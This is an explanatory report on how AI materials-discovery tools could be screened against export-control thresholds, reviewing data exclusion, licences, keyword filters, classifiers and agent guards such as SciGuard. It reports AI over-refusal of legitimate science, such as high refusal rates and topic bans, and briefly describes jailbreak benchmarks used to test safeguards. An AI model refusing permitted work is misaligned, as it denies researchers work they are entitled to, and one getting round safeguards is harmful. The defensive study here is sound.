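# Screening AI materials-discovery tools for proliferation-relevant outputs

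## What materials-discovery AI produces and how export controls describe materials

Materials-discovery tools are AI systems that propose new materials, or predict the properties of proposed ones, before anyone has made them. Researchers use them to look for better batteries, catalysts, magnets and hard coatings. Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission before sending abroad certain goods, software or technical information that could help somebody build weapons. The controls also cover materials, which officials often define with numbers, such as a strength, purity or diameter.

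Some newer materials-discovery tools let users specify a numerical value for a desired property. A chemist can ask for crystals with a given stiffness and get hundreds of suggestions. Governments control a few of the properties a user might ask for. The simplest safeguard is a keyword filter, which blocks requests or answers containing listed words or names, but a compound that nobody has made is unlikely to be on any list of names. Another option is to check each output's predicted properties against the thresholds in the control lists (the official lists of items that need an export licence). Whether that could work depends on exactly what the tools output and how precisely the lists describe materials.

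### What the tools take in and put out

A property predictor estimates a physical property of a material, such as its stiffness, from its composition or crystal structure. Researchers run the model over a database, rank the entries and examine the top ones. This method can find only materials already in the database. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the largest searches for previously unknown crystals have covered roughly one to ten million materials, a tiny fraction of the inorganic compounds that might be stable.

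A generative model outputs new candidate structures. *Inverse Design of Inorganic Compounds with Generative AI* (Kneiding, Morán-González et al., 2026) describes this as a reversal from predicting a compound's properties to generating compounds from desired properties, which chemists call inverse design. A model can generate compounds at random, to be sorted afterwards. According to the paper, chemists prefer conditional generation, where the user supplies a target and the model generates compounds intended to match it, because the space of possible inorganic compounds is close to infinite.

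The best-documented example is MatterGen, a model that generates inorganic crystals, built by Zeni and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft. A crystal repeats one small box of atoms, the unit cell, in every direction, so it can be described by the elements in the box, the positions of the atoms, and the shape of the box. The team took 607,683 stable structures with up to 20 atoms per box, scrambled them step by step, and trained a neural network to undo the scrambling. To generate a new crystal, the model starts from a random arrangement and unscrambles it until it reaches a plausible structure. Image generators use the same method, called diffusion.

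Steering the model requires a second round of training on structures labelled with the property of interest. The user then specifies the desired value. Zeni and colleagues did this for chemical make-up, symmetry, magnetic density, band gap (which governs a material's electronic behaviour) and bulk modulus (how strongly a solid resists squeezing from all sides). *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) later used the model to produce candidate structures for chips, fixing the elements to hafnium, zirconium and oxygen and setting a target for stability.

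Generating candidate materials does not require unusual resources. According to its model card, Microsoft Research's *MatterGen* has 46.8 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot, and can generate 1,000 structures in about two hours on a single graphics processor. MatterGen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's servers, and its MIT licence allows nearly any use. Microsoft's *MatterGen* page also offers it as a hosted service. The developers left some elements out of the training data, including most radioactive ones, and the model does not generate organic crystals.

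How good are the outputs? The usual yardstick is the share that are stable, unique and new, and Microsoft Research puts that share at 38.57% of 1,024 generated structures. Each of the three words has a narrow meaning here:

- Stable means that the structure's calculated energy is less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the "convex hull", the floor that the lowest-energy known compounds of those elements define. A compound far above the floor would tend to turn into something else.
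- Unique means that the structure matches no other structure in the same batch.
- New means that it matches nothing in a reference set of about 850,000 ordered and 118,000 disordered structures.

The 38.57% figure therefore rests on calculations and database look-ups. It also comes from generation without a target, so it does not measure how often the model generates a material with a requested property. Zeni and colleagues tested that separately by asking for a bulk modulus of 400 gigapascals (GPa), an extreme value that only two structures in their labelled data reached. They limited themselves to 180 checks with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical way to calculate a material's properties. MatterGen yielded 106 stable, unique and new structures above 400 GPa. Ranking existing candidates with a property predictor yielded 40, and that method was running out of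 new finds while MatterGen was not.

That result is impressive, but according to the model card, performance may degrade for extreme property values where the training data holds few similar structures. Both points probably matter for screening, because export controls mostly concern high performance. A generative model can produce materials well beyond its labelled examples, but its developers trust it least there.

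Using either kind of model once took some coding skill, but language-model agents are removing that requirement. Kneiding and colleagues describe language models as "wrappers" through which a user can communicate with other models. The review *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (2026) explains how such an agent works. Developers give the language model a task description and a catalogue of tools, with each tool's inputs and outputs. The language model picks a tool and an input, receives the result as an "observation", and repeats the process until it has an answer. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), the organisers' write-up of a 2025 hackathon, describes a small example called MAGE. A user types a request in ordinary language, and MAGE either predicts a property or generates crystal structures and estimates their stability. A safeguard could inspect both the user's typed request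 and the more exact call that the agent makes to the materials model.

### From a structure on a screen to a material

Materials-discovery tools all produce candidate materials, each described in a small file of elements, atomic coordinates and unit-cell dimensions, perhaps with some predicted properties. Someone still has to make the material, process it into a usable form and test it.

Few of the structures that Zeni and colleagues generated reached the laboratory. They generated 8,192 for each of four bulk modulus targets. Filters for novelty and calculated stability, plus a requirement that the material contain oxygen, reduced these to 75. Experts chose four of them to try to make, and one attempt succeeded, producing an oxide of tantalum and chromium.

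The target for that compound had been 200 GPa, and DFT gave 222 GPa for the structure as generated. The team then pressed a fine tip into the sample to measure a related stiffness, and from that estimated a bulk modulus of up to 169 GPa. The paper fairly states, based on this estimate, that the measured property came within 20% of the target. For screening, the comparison with the computed figure is more informative, because a screen would have relied on that figure, and the estimate is about 24% below it. Some of this shortfall may be due to the sample, a powder that was probably not fully compact. One compound also provides little basis for a general error rate.

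Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, re-examined the published X-ray data for this compound and concluded that it was not new. Chemists first reported essentially the same material in 1971, and versions of it were in MatterGen's training data. The confusion arose because the real material is disordered. Its tantalum and chromium atoms share the same sites at random, but the databases and the model represent them in a fixed order, so one substance can appear as several. Zeni and colleagues had designed their matching software to deal with this problem, but it missed this case. Juelsholt concludes that a human has to inspect each predicted compound before anyone calls it novel.

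Juelsholt examined a single compound and gives no rate, so it is hard to say how much this undermines the 38.57% figure. But it bears directly on control lists, because if software cannot reliably match a generated structure to a known substance, it cannot reliably identify listed substances either.

Meeting one target property does not make a material useful. Zeni and colleagues note that a superhard material also needs a high shear modulus, that a permanent magnet needs the right magnetic order and has to keep it at working temperature, and that experiment remains "the ultimate test". Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering*, add that most machine-learning models in the field don't state the range of inputs over which their predictions are reliable. Accuracy tends to drop for materials unlike the training data, which is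 a problem for tools meant to find materials unlike the known ones.

### The four regimes and what a licence is

Four groups of governments, known as the multilateral export control regimes, agree most of the entries that end up on national control lists.

Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 in response to a nuclear explosion the year before. It has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026) and keeps two lists, a Trigger List of specifically nuclear items and a Dual-Use List of industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. The Australia Group does the same job for chemical and biological weapons, with 42 countries and the European Union as participants (Australia Group, 2026). The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and the items that go into them. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broader range of dual-use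 goods. Its 42 members, including the United States and Russia, maintain a Munitions List of 22 categories and a separate dual-use list, and update both every year.

The regimes do not issue licences, and their lists are not legally binding until a government writes them into its own law. The Australia Group states explicitly that each participant keeps sovereign control over licensing and enforcement. In the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), a letter beneath an entry shows which regime it came from: N for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, M for the missile regime, W for Wassenaar, and A for the Australia Group. The document has no legal force of its own and reproduces, for exporters' convenience, what several statutes and regulations contain.

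Changes agreed by the export-control regimes take time to reach EU and national lists. In December 2025, Wassenaar Arrangement members revised entries for lasers, cameras and ceramic composite materials, among others, and deleted some that no longer had military significance, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission announced an update bringing the EU list into line with the regimes' 2025 decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Britain's latest amendments were set to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a repost of the official notice. Because there is no single set of numbers to copy into software, a developer would have to choose a jurisdiction and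 track its changes.

Listed materials such as beryllium and carbon fibre are traded routinely, but exporting them requires a licence, which is a government's permission to make a transfer. An official reviews the deal first. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the official should consider whether the receiving country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections, whether the item suits the stated purpose and the purpose suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has been involved in clandestine procurement. Before approving the transfer, the supplier government should also obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item, and an assurance that it will not go into a nuclear explosive. The guidelines add a catch-all control for unlisted items that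 may be meant for use in a nuclear explosive.

The threshold in an export-control entry triggers a judgement about a particular buyer and purpose. Screening software that used these thresholds would flag materials that meet them, but something else would have to supply the judgement about the buyer and purpose.

### The anatomy of a list entry

The materials section of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's July 2023 dual-use list has twenty short entries. The entries use four different ways to identify a material.

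An export control entry can simply name a substance, as in the entry for chlorine trifluoride, which consists of the name and formula. Under a general note, a description with no further qualification covers every variety of the item.

An entry can also define a material by its composition. The hafnium entry covers the metal and any alloy or compound with more than 60% hafnium by weight. Bismuth is covered only if it is at least 99.99% pure and contains less than ten parts per million of silver. Boron is covered if it has been enriched in one isotope beyond the natural level. Composition tests suit generated crystals best, since anyone can calculate weight percentages from a formula. But they also cover materials with unrelated uses. Hafnium oxide, a routine insulator in computer chips, meets the entry because it is about 85% hafnium by weight, even though its use in transistors has nothing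 to do with reactors.

A third way to describe a controlled material is to set a threshold for a measured property. Carbon and aramid fibres are controlled if their "specific modulus" is at least 12.7 million metres or their "specific tensile strength" is at least 235,000 metres. Both values are in metres because they are stiffness or strength divided by the material's weight per unit volume. The entry requires them to be measured at 23 ± 2 °C and 50 ± 5% relative humidity. The control therefore depends on a laboratory test of a physical specimen, and a predicted value is at best an estimate of the result.

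Finally, export controls describe some materials by form or intended use. They cover tungsten in hollow cylinders of a certain size and weight, and certain platinum-coated catalysts if they were "specially designed or prepared" for recovering tritium or producing heavy water. Exemptions work the same way. The beryllium entry exempts emeralds and aquamarines but otherwise covers every beryllium compound.

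Most entries combine several of these tests, and what they control depends on whether the tests are joined by "and" or "or". Carbon fibre is controlled if it meets either of its two thresholds, while glass fibre, which has lower thresholds, must meet both. The table shows a simplified sample of entries and omits most of the exemptions.

| Material named | Composition | Measured property | Form, size or use |
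|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine trifluoride | none | none | none |
| Hafnium | Metal, or alloys and compounds over 60% hafnium by weight | none | none |
| Carbon or aramid fibre | none | Specific modulus of 12.7 million m or more, *or* specific tensile strength of 235,000 m or more | Continuous filaments, yarns, rovings, tows or tapes |
| Nickel | 99.0% pure or better | none | Powder *and* mean particle size under 10 µm |
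| Tungsten | Metal, carbide, or alloys over 90% tungsten by weight | none | Hollow cylinder, 100–300 mm inside diameter, *and* over 20 kg; not if specially designed as weights or gamma-ray collimators |

Much of what these entries describe is absent from a generative model's output. A unit cell of twenty atoms does not specify an inside diameter, a particle size or a mass such as 20 kg. It also does not specify strength, which some alloy entries do.

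Every measured property in this section also applies only to a named family of materials. Carbon fibre and glass fibre each have a threshold, for example, but fibre in general does not. A new substance outside the named families could therefore surpass every threshold in the section without meeting any entry. Lists elsewhere do contain performance clauses, most notably for explosives, which cover any unnamed material whose measured performance exceeds a stated value. Such clauses are unusual for structural materials on the nuclear list.

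### Where the two halves meet

Export controls cover information as well as goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls "technology", meaning specific information required to develop, produce or use a listed item, and it counts design research and design data as part of development. The UK definition gives formulae, models and algorithms as examples of the forms this information can take. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and these exemptions presumably cover a good deal of academic materials work. Still, an AI system that designs materials produces the kind of information these rules address.

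In a long review of their field dated January 2026, the materials scientists Peivaste and colleagues warn of "dual-use discovery", in which a model might propose a composition that is hazardous or easy to turn into a weapon. They cite earlier complaints that developers release scientific AI tools without enough evaluation of misuse, and they call for ethical guidelines and possibly new regulation, giving compliance with export controls as one example. The passage is a single paragraph and offers no method, so it shows little more than that people in the field have begun to recognise the problem.

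The regimes are at a similar stage. Participants in the Australia Group's June 2026 meeting discussed artificial intelligence and, in the chair's words, "noted both its benefits and risks".

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that systems which search the literature, generate designs, plan experiments and control laboratory equipment intensify the dual-use problem because they connect steps that used to be separate. That would weaken the protection that the gap between a candidate and a finished material now provides, though one success in four attempts to make MatterGen's compounds suggests that a fair amount of the gap remained in 2025. The same paper recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions, and warns against restricting whole fields of science. A numerical threshold is one way to define a dangerous capability, and governments have already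 agreed on it, but for inspecting goods that had already been made.

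## Safeguards that chemistry and materials AI tools have today

Developers have mostly protected chemistry and materials tools by removing data before training, attaching conditions to the download, or checking users' requests and the model's outputs, rather than by setting numerical thresholds. For an open-weight model, only the first two are dependable, because the developer cannot check requests or outputs once the model runs on someone else's computer.

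General-purpose chatbots have the most developed protections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Specialised science models seem to have had less attention. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) presents a language model adapted for chemistry. It lists misuse safeguards as something developers could add, and warns that they would need careful design to avoid blocking legitimate research.

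### Removing or spoiling training data

Before training MatterGen, its developers removed every structure that contained a noble gas, technetium, promethium or any element with an atomic number above 84. The training data therefore held no compounds of uranium (element 92) or plutonium (element 94). Microsoft Research lists crystals of radioactive elements as outside the model's scope.

Microsoft does not present these exclusions as a nonproliferation measure. In a data summary from December 2025, Microsoft (2025) attributes them to "the intended model scope and computational feasibility". That explanation fits the noble gases well, since they form very few solid compounds. The exact cut-off varies between documents. *Alex_MP-20_train*, the public dataset page by Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, puts it at atomic number 84 or higher, which makes a difference only for polonium.

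Whatever the motive, the exclusion makes the downloaded model close to useless for uranium and plutonium compounds. It does not cover most other controlled materials. Beryllium, boron, nickel, hafnium, tungsten and bismuth are all on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, and all have atomic numbers of 83 or less. Developers could hardly exclude these too, because a tool without nickel would be of little use to anyone working on batteries or steel. Users may also retrain MatterGen on their own data, so the exclusion applies only to the model as Microsoft released it.

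An older paper, *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023), proposed corrupting sensitive data instead of deleting it. The proposal was a response to a demonstration in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents.

Under the proposal, the publisher of a dataset first marks a sensitive region, for example every entry whose measured value exceeds a cut-off, and then adds random noise to only those entries. A model trained on the published version should predict ordinary compounds well and sensitive ones badly, with a much larger expected squared error inside the sensitive region than outside it.

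Prediction error includes bias, which is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance, which is how much they scatter from one trained model to the next. Campbell and colleagues found that adding noise to the measured values raised the variance but hardly changed the bias. Adding noise to the descriptions of the compounds raised both and pulled extreme predictions towards the middle. This is useful for a safeguard because someone looking for a weapon material presumably wants the extremes.

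The sensitive region in this scheme can be a threshold on a measured property, much like a control parameter, so a publisher could in principle copy the cut-offs from a control list. But the evidence for the method is thin, because none of the tests involved a hazardous property. They used a cubic curve, synthetic data from a randomly initialised neural network, and measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fat.

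Campbell and colleagues also found that simply deleting the sensitive entries often degraded predictions enough. They object to deletion because the publisher cannot control how well a model extrapolates to the missing entries. MatterGen's success with extreme stiffness targets partly supports their objection.

Adding noise to data worsens the toxicity predictions that chemists use to avoid making something poisonous by accident. It also does nothing about data that people have already copied, and MatterGen's training data came from two openly licensed databases. Campbell and colleagues aim their method at individuals and small groups, because a state could rebuild the datasets for itself. This limits the method's value for nonproliferation, where states are the main worry.

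### Licences and access

Some developers leave the model intact but restrict who may have it and how they may use it. UMA (Universal Models for Atoms) is a family of open-weight models from Meta that predict how atoms interact, so researchers can estimate properties without a full quantum-mechanical calculation. Its terms are much stricter than MatterGen's.

Meta's *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025) forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", for weapon development, and for any materials or activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on arms exports. Applicants must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation before downloading the files. Meta withholds the models from China, Russia, Belarus and all comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions.

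The policy's ban on use in nuclear industries goes well beyond the control lists. Read literally, it would stop an engineer from using UMA to study corrosion in a civilian power station. But the policy adds very little for most of the materials discussed so far, because ITAR covers arms and these are dual-use goods under separate rules. For them, the licence only requires users to obey trade control laws, which they already had to do. Users also have to work out whether a material is controlled, since the model gives no warning.

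Meta states that it "does not process any information or provide any service" in relation to the use of the models, so it will not see a breach of the licence terms as it happens after the download. If it learns of one, it can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the files and stop using them. The licence gives an email address for reporting violations. It also requires anyone who publishes results to acknowledge the models. This helps Meta find some open research that uses them, but it does not reveal secret work.

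These terms probably influence universities and companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. A covert weapons programme would presumably ignore them. The access form may be a stronger safeguard than the list of prohibited uses, since it screens out some applicants and leaves a record of the others. But the form relies on the information applicants supply, and the record covers only people who download from Meta's own page, who can legally pass the files on under the same terms.

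Acceptable use policies are common among AI developers, though few concentrate on weapons. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of language, image, audio and video models as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Only seven policies explicitly prohibited weapons content, compared with 26 for disinformation. The count of seven somewhat understates coverage, because Klyman recorded a category only where the wording was nearly identical, and a general ban on illegal activity would cover some weapons work. Developers have probably revised many of these policies since.

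Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their acceptable use policies, and noted that scrupulous enforcement can shut out legitimate researchers. The same paper distinguishes these policies, which are binding contracts, from model cards, which only describe a model. When Microsoft Research lists crystals of radioactive elements as "out of scope" in MatterGen's model card, it is warning users that the model handles them badly, but it doesn't prohibit users from generating them.

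### Keyword filters and their two errors

A developer who hosts a model on its own servers can inspect each request and answer. The simplest check is a keyword filter. It runs quickly and takes little compute, and anyone can understand why it blocked something, but it blocks some harmless text and misses some harmful text.

One error is to refuse legitimate science. A mining engineer or a history student may have good reason to write "explosive" or "plutonium", respectively. Over-refusal is common enough that researchers now build tests for it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) includes a generator that writes harmless questions in everyday language, full of sensitive terms that might trigger a false refusal.

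Refusing questions because of their topic has the same effect, even without a word list. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) was partly motivated by an Anthropic restriction on discussing chemical methods for recycling plastic. The restriction apparently existed because the chemicals could also do harm. Noever and McKee complain that it banned the topic outright when a warning would have been enough.

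Keyword filters can also miss dangerous content that contains no flagged word. Chemists can write the same molecule as a common name, a systematic name or a SMILES string, which encodes its structure as a line of symbols. A filter that lists only the common name will not recognise the others. For drugs, the list also goes out of date. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), which proposes a screening system for chemistry requests, notes that new psychoactive substances and analogues of controlled drugs keep adding to the chemicals that authorities have to monitor, which strains both list-based screening and language-based refusals.

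Filtering is even harder for materials-discovery tools. A newly generated crystal has no common name, and the request may be only a target value for stiffness, so a filter has nothing to catch in either one except perhaps the names of the elements.

A developer could add the elements to the list to catch more dangerous requests, but the filter would again refuse legitimate work. It would have blocked the semiconductor researchers who used MatterGen to design hafnium oxides for chips. The trade-off looks poor for materials because most people who ask about nickel or tungsten have nothing to do with weapons.

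### Measuring refusals

Several groups have measured how often language models refuse scientific questions. Their tests mostly cover drugs, poisons, explosives and pathogens, so they give only indirect evidence about materials. They still show how to score a safeguard.

Noever and McKee tested four models on 512 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, Grok-2 refused 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 10%, and a Mistral model attempted them all. These models are now long out of date. Controlled substances made up 86% of the prompts, and some prompts asked for things that a model arguably should refuse, such as how to make a designer drug. Claude was therefore cautious, but its refusal rate doesn't show how many of its refusals were mistakes.

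A high refusal rate can therefore be good or bad, depending on the questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8b, a small open-weight model from Meta, refused 92.7% of the questions on one test of harmful chemistry requests, while most models complied to a degree that the report calls concerning. Judging whether Llama's result is good would also require its refusal rate on harmless chemistry questions.

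*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) measures whether a model answers requests about benign molecules and refuses requests about restricted ones. Its test set contains 50 benign molecules, 32 explosives, and 50 each of poisons, chemical warfare agents, controlled drugs and substances banned in sport, for a total of 282. The score is the geometric mean of the share of benign requests that the model answers and its refusal rate averaged over the five restricted categories.

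A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing, whereas an ordinary average would give both 0.5. A model that refuses 90% of restricted requests scores 0.9 if it also refuses 10% of benign ones, and about 0.67 if it refuses half of them. The index counts the two errors equally, which people could reasonably dispute, because failing to refuse one request for a chemical weapon might matter more than wrongly refusing many benign requests.

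The benchmark also uses SMILES strings as prompts for its main scores, so it tests whether a model recognises a structure without being given its name, which is closer to what a materials safeguard would have to do.

*RefusalBench* (2026) examines why refusal rate "misranks" models on biology prompts. It tested 19 models on 141 research prompts and on a separate set of 15 prompts with no defensive or medical context. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the separate set. Each model received each of those 15 prompts five times, for 1,425 calls in all.

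The scoring depends partly on word matching. Software scans the first 600 characters of each reply for strong refusal phrases and counts an empty reply as a refusal. A reply that apologized first and then answered the question could presumably count as a refusal too.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that chemistry needs its own safety tests instead of generic chatbot scores. It cites ChemSafetyBench, a set of more than 30,000 samples on chemical properties, legal uses and synthesis methods. By the same reasoning, materials science would need its own tests, because a model that refuses every question about nerve agents could still answer dangerous questions about alloys.

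### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can do better than a word list because it takes the whole conversation into account. It is a separate AI model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories, as a spam filter does. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic announced on 21 August 2025 a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

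Anthropic built a nuclear-risk classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff first spent a year in a secure environment probing Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for weaknesses. They then gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators at a classification level that allowed sharing, and the company turned it into the classifier. To protect the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

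The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Every error was therefore a missed weapons query. A miss rate of 5.2% gives an overall error rate of 3.8% only if about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries. A set of just over 300 prompts would then include only about 80 harmless ones.

No false alarms in 80 is a good result, but a classifier with a 3% false-alarm rate would have about a 9% chance of achieving it. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a 3% rate could produce far more false alarms than genuine cases.

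Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on a percentage of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team, who did not know it was running. Anthropic does not give a detection rate for real traffic.

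These safeguards may carry over only partly to materials-discovery tools. A conversation about weapons usually contains clues to its purpose, but a call to a generative model may consist of three chemical elements and a number, and a battery company or a weapons laboratory could make the same call. A classifier could read the surrounding conversation if the user works through a chatbot, but there is none to read if the user runs the model directly.

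Stewart (2024) points out in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs* that a classifier learns from examples, so somebody first has to identify every kind of problematic output. The NNSA could draw on decades of secret knowledge to do this for nuclear weapons, but no such examples exist for a material that nobody has made.

Stewart also notes that anyone who runs an open model can leave the classifier out, and that moderation hinders nonproliferation researchers who need to analyse the same topics. Stewart suggests letting some vetted users bypass the classifier under careful control, possibly with restrictions by nationality because export rules may apply to the answers. This seems sensible and would suit materials research, where the people with the best reasons to ask about controlled properties mostly work for identifiable institutions, though somebody would have to do the vetting.

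### Agents that check the request and the compound

Newer designs check the chemistry as well as the wording of the request. *ChemGuard-MS* screens the molecule and classifies the user's intent separately, because asking how to dispose of a poison safely is different from asking how to make it. This separation probably helps less in materials-discovery tools, since nearly every user wants the same thing, a new structure or a predicted property.

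SciGuard is the most fully documented system. *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes how it places a language model between the user and a set of chemistry tools, so that users cannot reach the tools directly. The model receives the request with written principles and examples, looks up the substance in chemical and hazard databases, and retrieves relevant passages of law. It can then call a tool, ask the user for confirmation, or refuse, and it repeats the cycle until it has an answer.

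He and colleagues also built a benchmark, SciMT, to test it. The benchmark has 432 risky requests, 70 multiple-choice questions on laws, including import and export controls, a set of questions on chemical safety, and 60 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Another language model graded the answers to the risky requests and jailbreaks for harmlessness on a scale up to 5, and human assessors checked a subset. The table shows some of the results.

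| System | Risky requests (out of 5) | Jailbreaks (out of 5) | Legal questions correct | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.89 | 4.33 | 68.6% | 87.5% |
| ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent, with GPT-4 | 4.92 | 4.88 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| SciGuard with GPT-4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B alone | 4.63 | 2.85 | 40.0% | 63.8% |
| SciGuard with Mixtral 8x7B | 4.91 | 3.43 | 72.9% | 70.0% |
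| Llama-2-7B alone | 4.95 | 4.83 | 54.3% | 38.8% |

SciGuard's perfect score on risky requests is only a small improvement over GPT-4 alone, which was already close to the maximum. The jailbreak comparison also favors SciGuard, because He and colleagues had discarded any jailbreak prompt on which GPT-4 scored a full 5, which was bound to lower GPT-4's result. Llama-2-7B beat GPT-4 on both safety tests but got most of the science questions wrong, another example of why harmlessness alone is not enough.

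SciGuard's largest gain was on the legal questions, which matter most for export controls. It raised GPT-4's score from 48 correct answers out of 70 to 59. He et al. credit the retrieval of legal texts, and the score fell noticeably when they switched retrieval off. Still, 11 wrong answers out of 70 is a lot for a system that decides what people may see. Current language models would presumably do better than GPT-4, but the published scores do not cover them.

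SciGuard relies partly on what users say about themselves, which may be false, and it can restrict safe substances or overlook dangerous ones, as He and colleagues acknowledge. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis* argues more generally that safety cannot depend solely on one generative model approving another. It recommends separating what a system can do from what it is permitted to do. The language model may propose an action, but identity checks, lists of allowed actions, stock restrictions and staged authorisation determine whether the laboratory carries it out. These controls would still work for a new material that no safeguard had recognised, provided the user depended on someone else's laboratory.

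SciGuard has two further weaknesses for materials. It protects only tools that users cannot run themselves, which excludes MatterGen and UMA as their developers now distribute them. Its criteria for danger also come from chemistry. The substances in its risky requests are mainly toxic, explosive, flammable, radioactive or addictive, but a carbon fibre can be strong enough to need an export licence and still be safe to handle.

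When SciGuard is given an unfamiliar compound, it can call a property predictor and take the result into account, so it does not depend entirely on finding the compound's name in a database. He et al. used predictors for properties such as toxicity and left the language model to weigh the result without comparing it to a fixed legal limit.

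## Screening by predicted properties instead of keywords

Governments have already set numerical control thresholds for many materials, and a threshold-based screen would compare each output's predicted properties with them. No materials-discovery tool appears to do this yet, although researchers have built several of the components for other purposes.

### What a screen would compare

The screen would need two inputs. The first is the candidate's composition, structure and any predicted properties, preferably with an error estimate for each prediction. The second is a machine-readable control list, with each entry converted into a set of tests that keeps its exemptions and every "and" or "or" that joins them. This input also has to include the list's country and date.

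A material can meet a test, fail it, or have an undetermined result. Undetermined results would be common because a generated structure doesn't specify the material's size or form. For the nickel powder entry, the screen could report that the candidate meets the purity test but that its particle size is unknown, so it could not determine whether the entry applies.

The screen would therefore be more useful if it returned the entry that might apply, the predicted value next to the threshold, and the tests it could not run, rather than a plain yes or no. A person could then see whether a candidate is far past the threshold or only just meets it.

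The same comparison works on requests. If a user sets a target value above a threshold, software can flag the request before the model generates anything, whereas a keyword filter would miss it because the target contains no keyword. The table compares a threshold screen with the two older methods.

| | Keyword filter | Structure matching | Threshold screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Words in the request or answer with listed names | A compound's structure with listed compounds and families | Composition and predicted properties with control parameters |
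| A new material without a name | Misses it | Catches it if it belongs to a listed family | Catches it if an entry covers that type of material and the tool predicts the right property |
| Typical false alarm | A harmless question containing a listed word | A harmless member of a broad family | A harmless material with an overestimated property |
| What it depends on | An up-to-date list of words | Structures that software can match reliably | Accurate predictions |

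Structure matching suits molecules, because chemists can define a family of molecules by the core they share. Most control-list entries for alloys and fibres give no structure to match, only composition and performance, so a screen must rely mainly on those. However, current tools do not predict several of the listed properties. Biosecurity has moved in the same direction, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends screening designed genetic sequences for hazardous function as well as for similarity to known sequences.

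### Software that already checks control lists

The best-documented list-checking software deals with chemical weapons. In *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List*, Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) compare two ways of writing a control list. The Australia Group listed 89 precursors (ingredients for chemical weapons) individually, by name and registry number. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, also lists whole families of chemicals, each defined by a molecular core with variable groups attached.

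The treaty covers far more chemicals than the Australia Group's list. The first entry in the treaty's Schedule 1 alone covers more than two million, including many that nobody has made. For one type of nerve-agent precursor, the treaty covers a family of ten molecules, or 84 known chemicals counting salts and other variants. The Australia Group's list covers one of those ten molecules and its salt.

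Costanzi and colleagues explain that the Australia Group uses the narrower list because it writes for export-control officers, who seldom have much training in chemistry and have to work quickly. An officer can look up a name but can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar molecule belongs to a family. The treaty's lists are mainly for inspectors, who can make that judgment.

The researchers built a prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT), to close this gap. An officer enters a name, a registry number or a text code for the structure. Within a few seconds, the software converts this entry into a molecular structure, standardises it so that variants of the same chemical count as one, and checks it against both the individual chemicals and the families.

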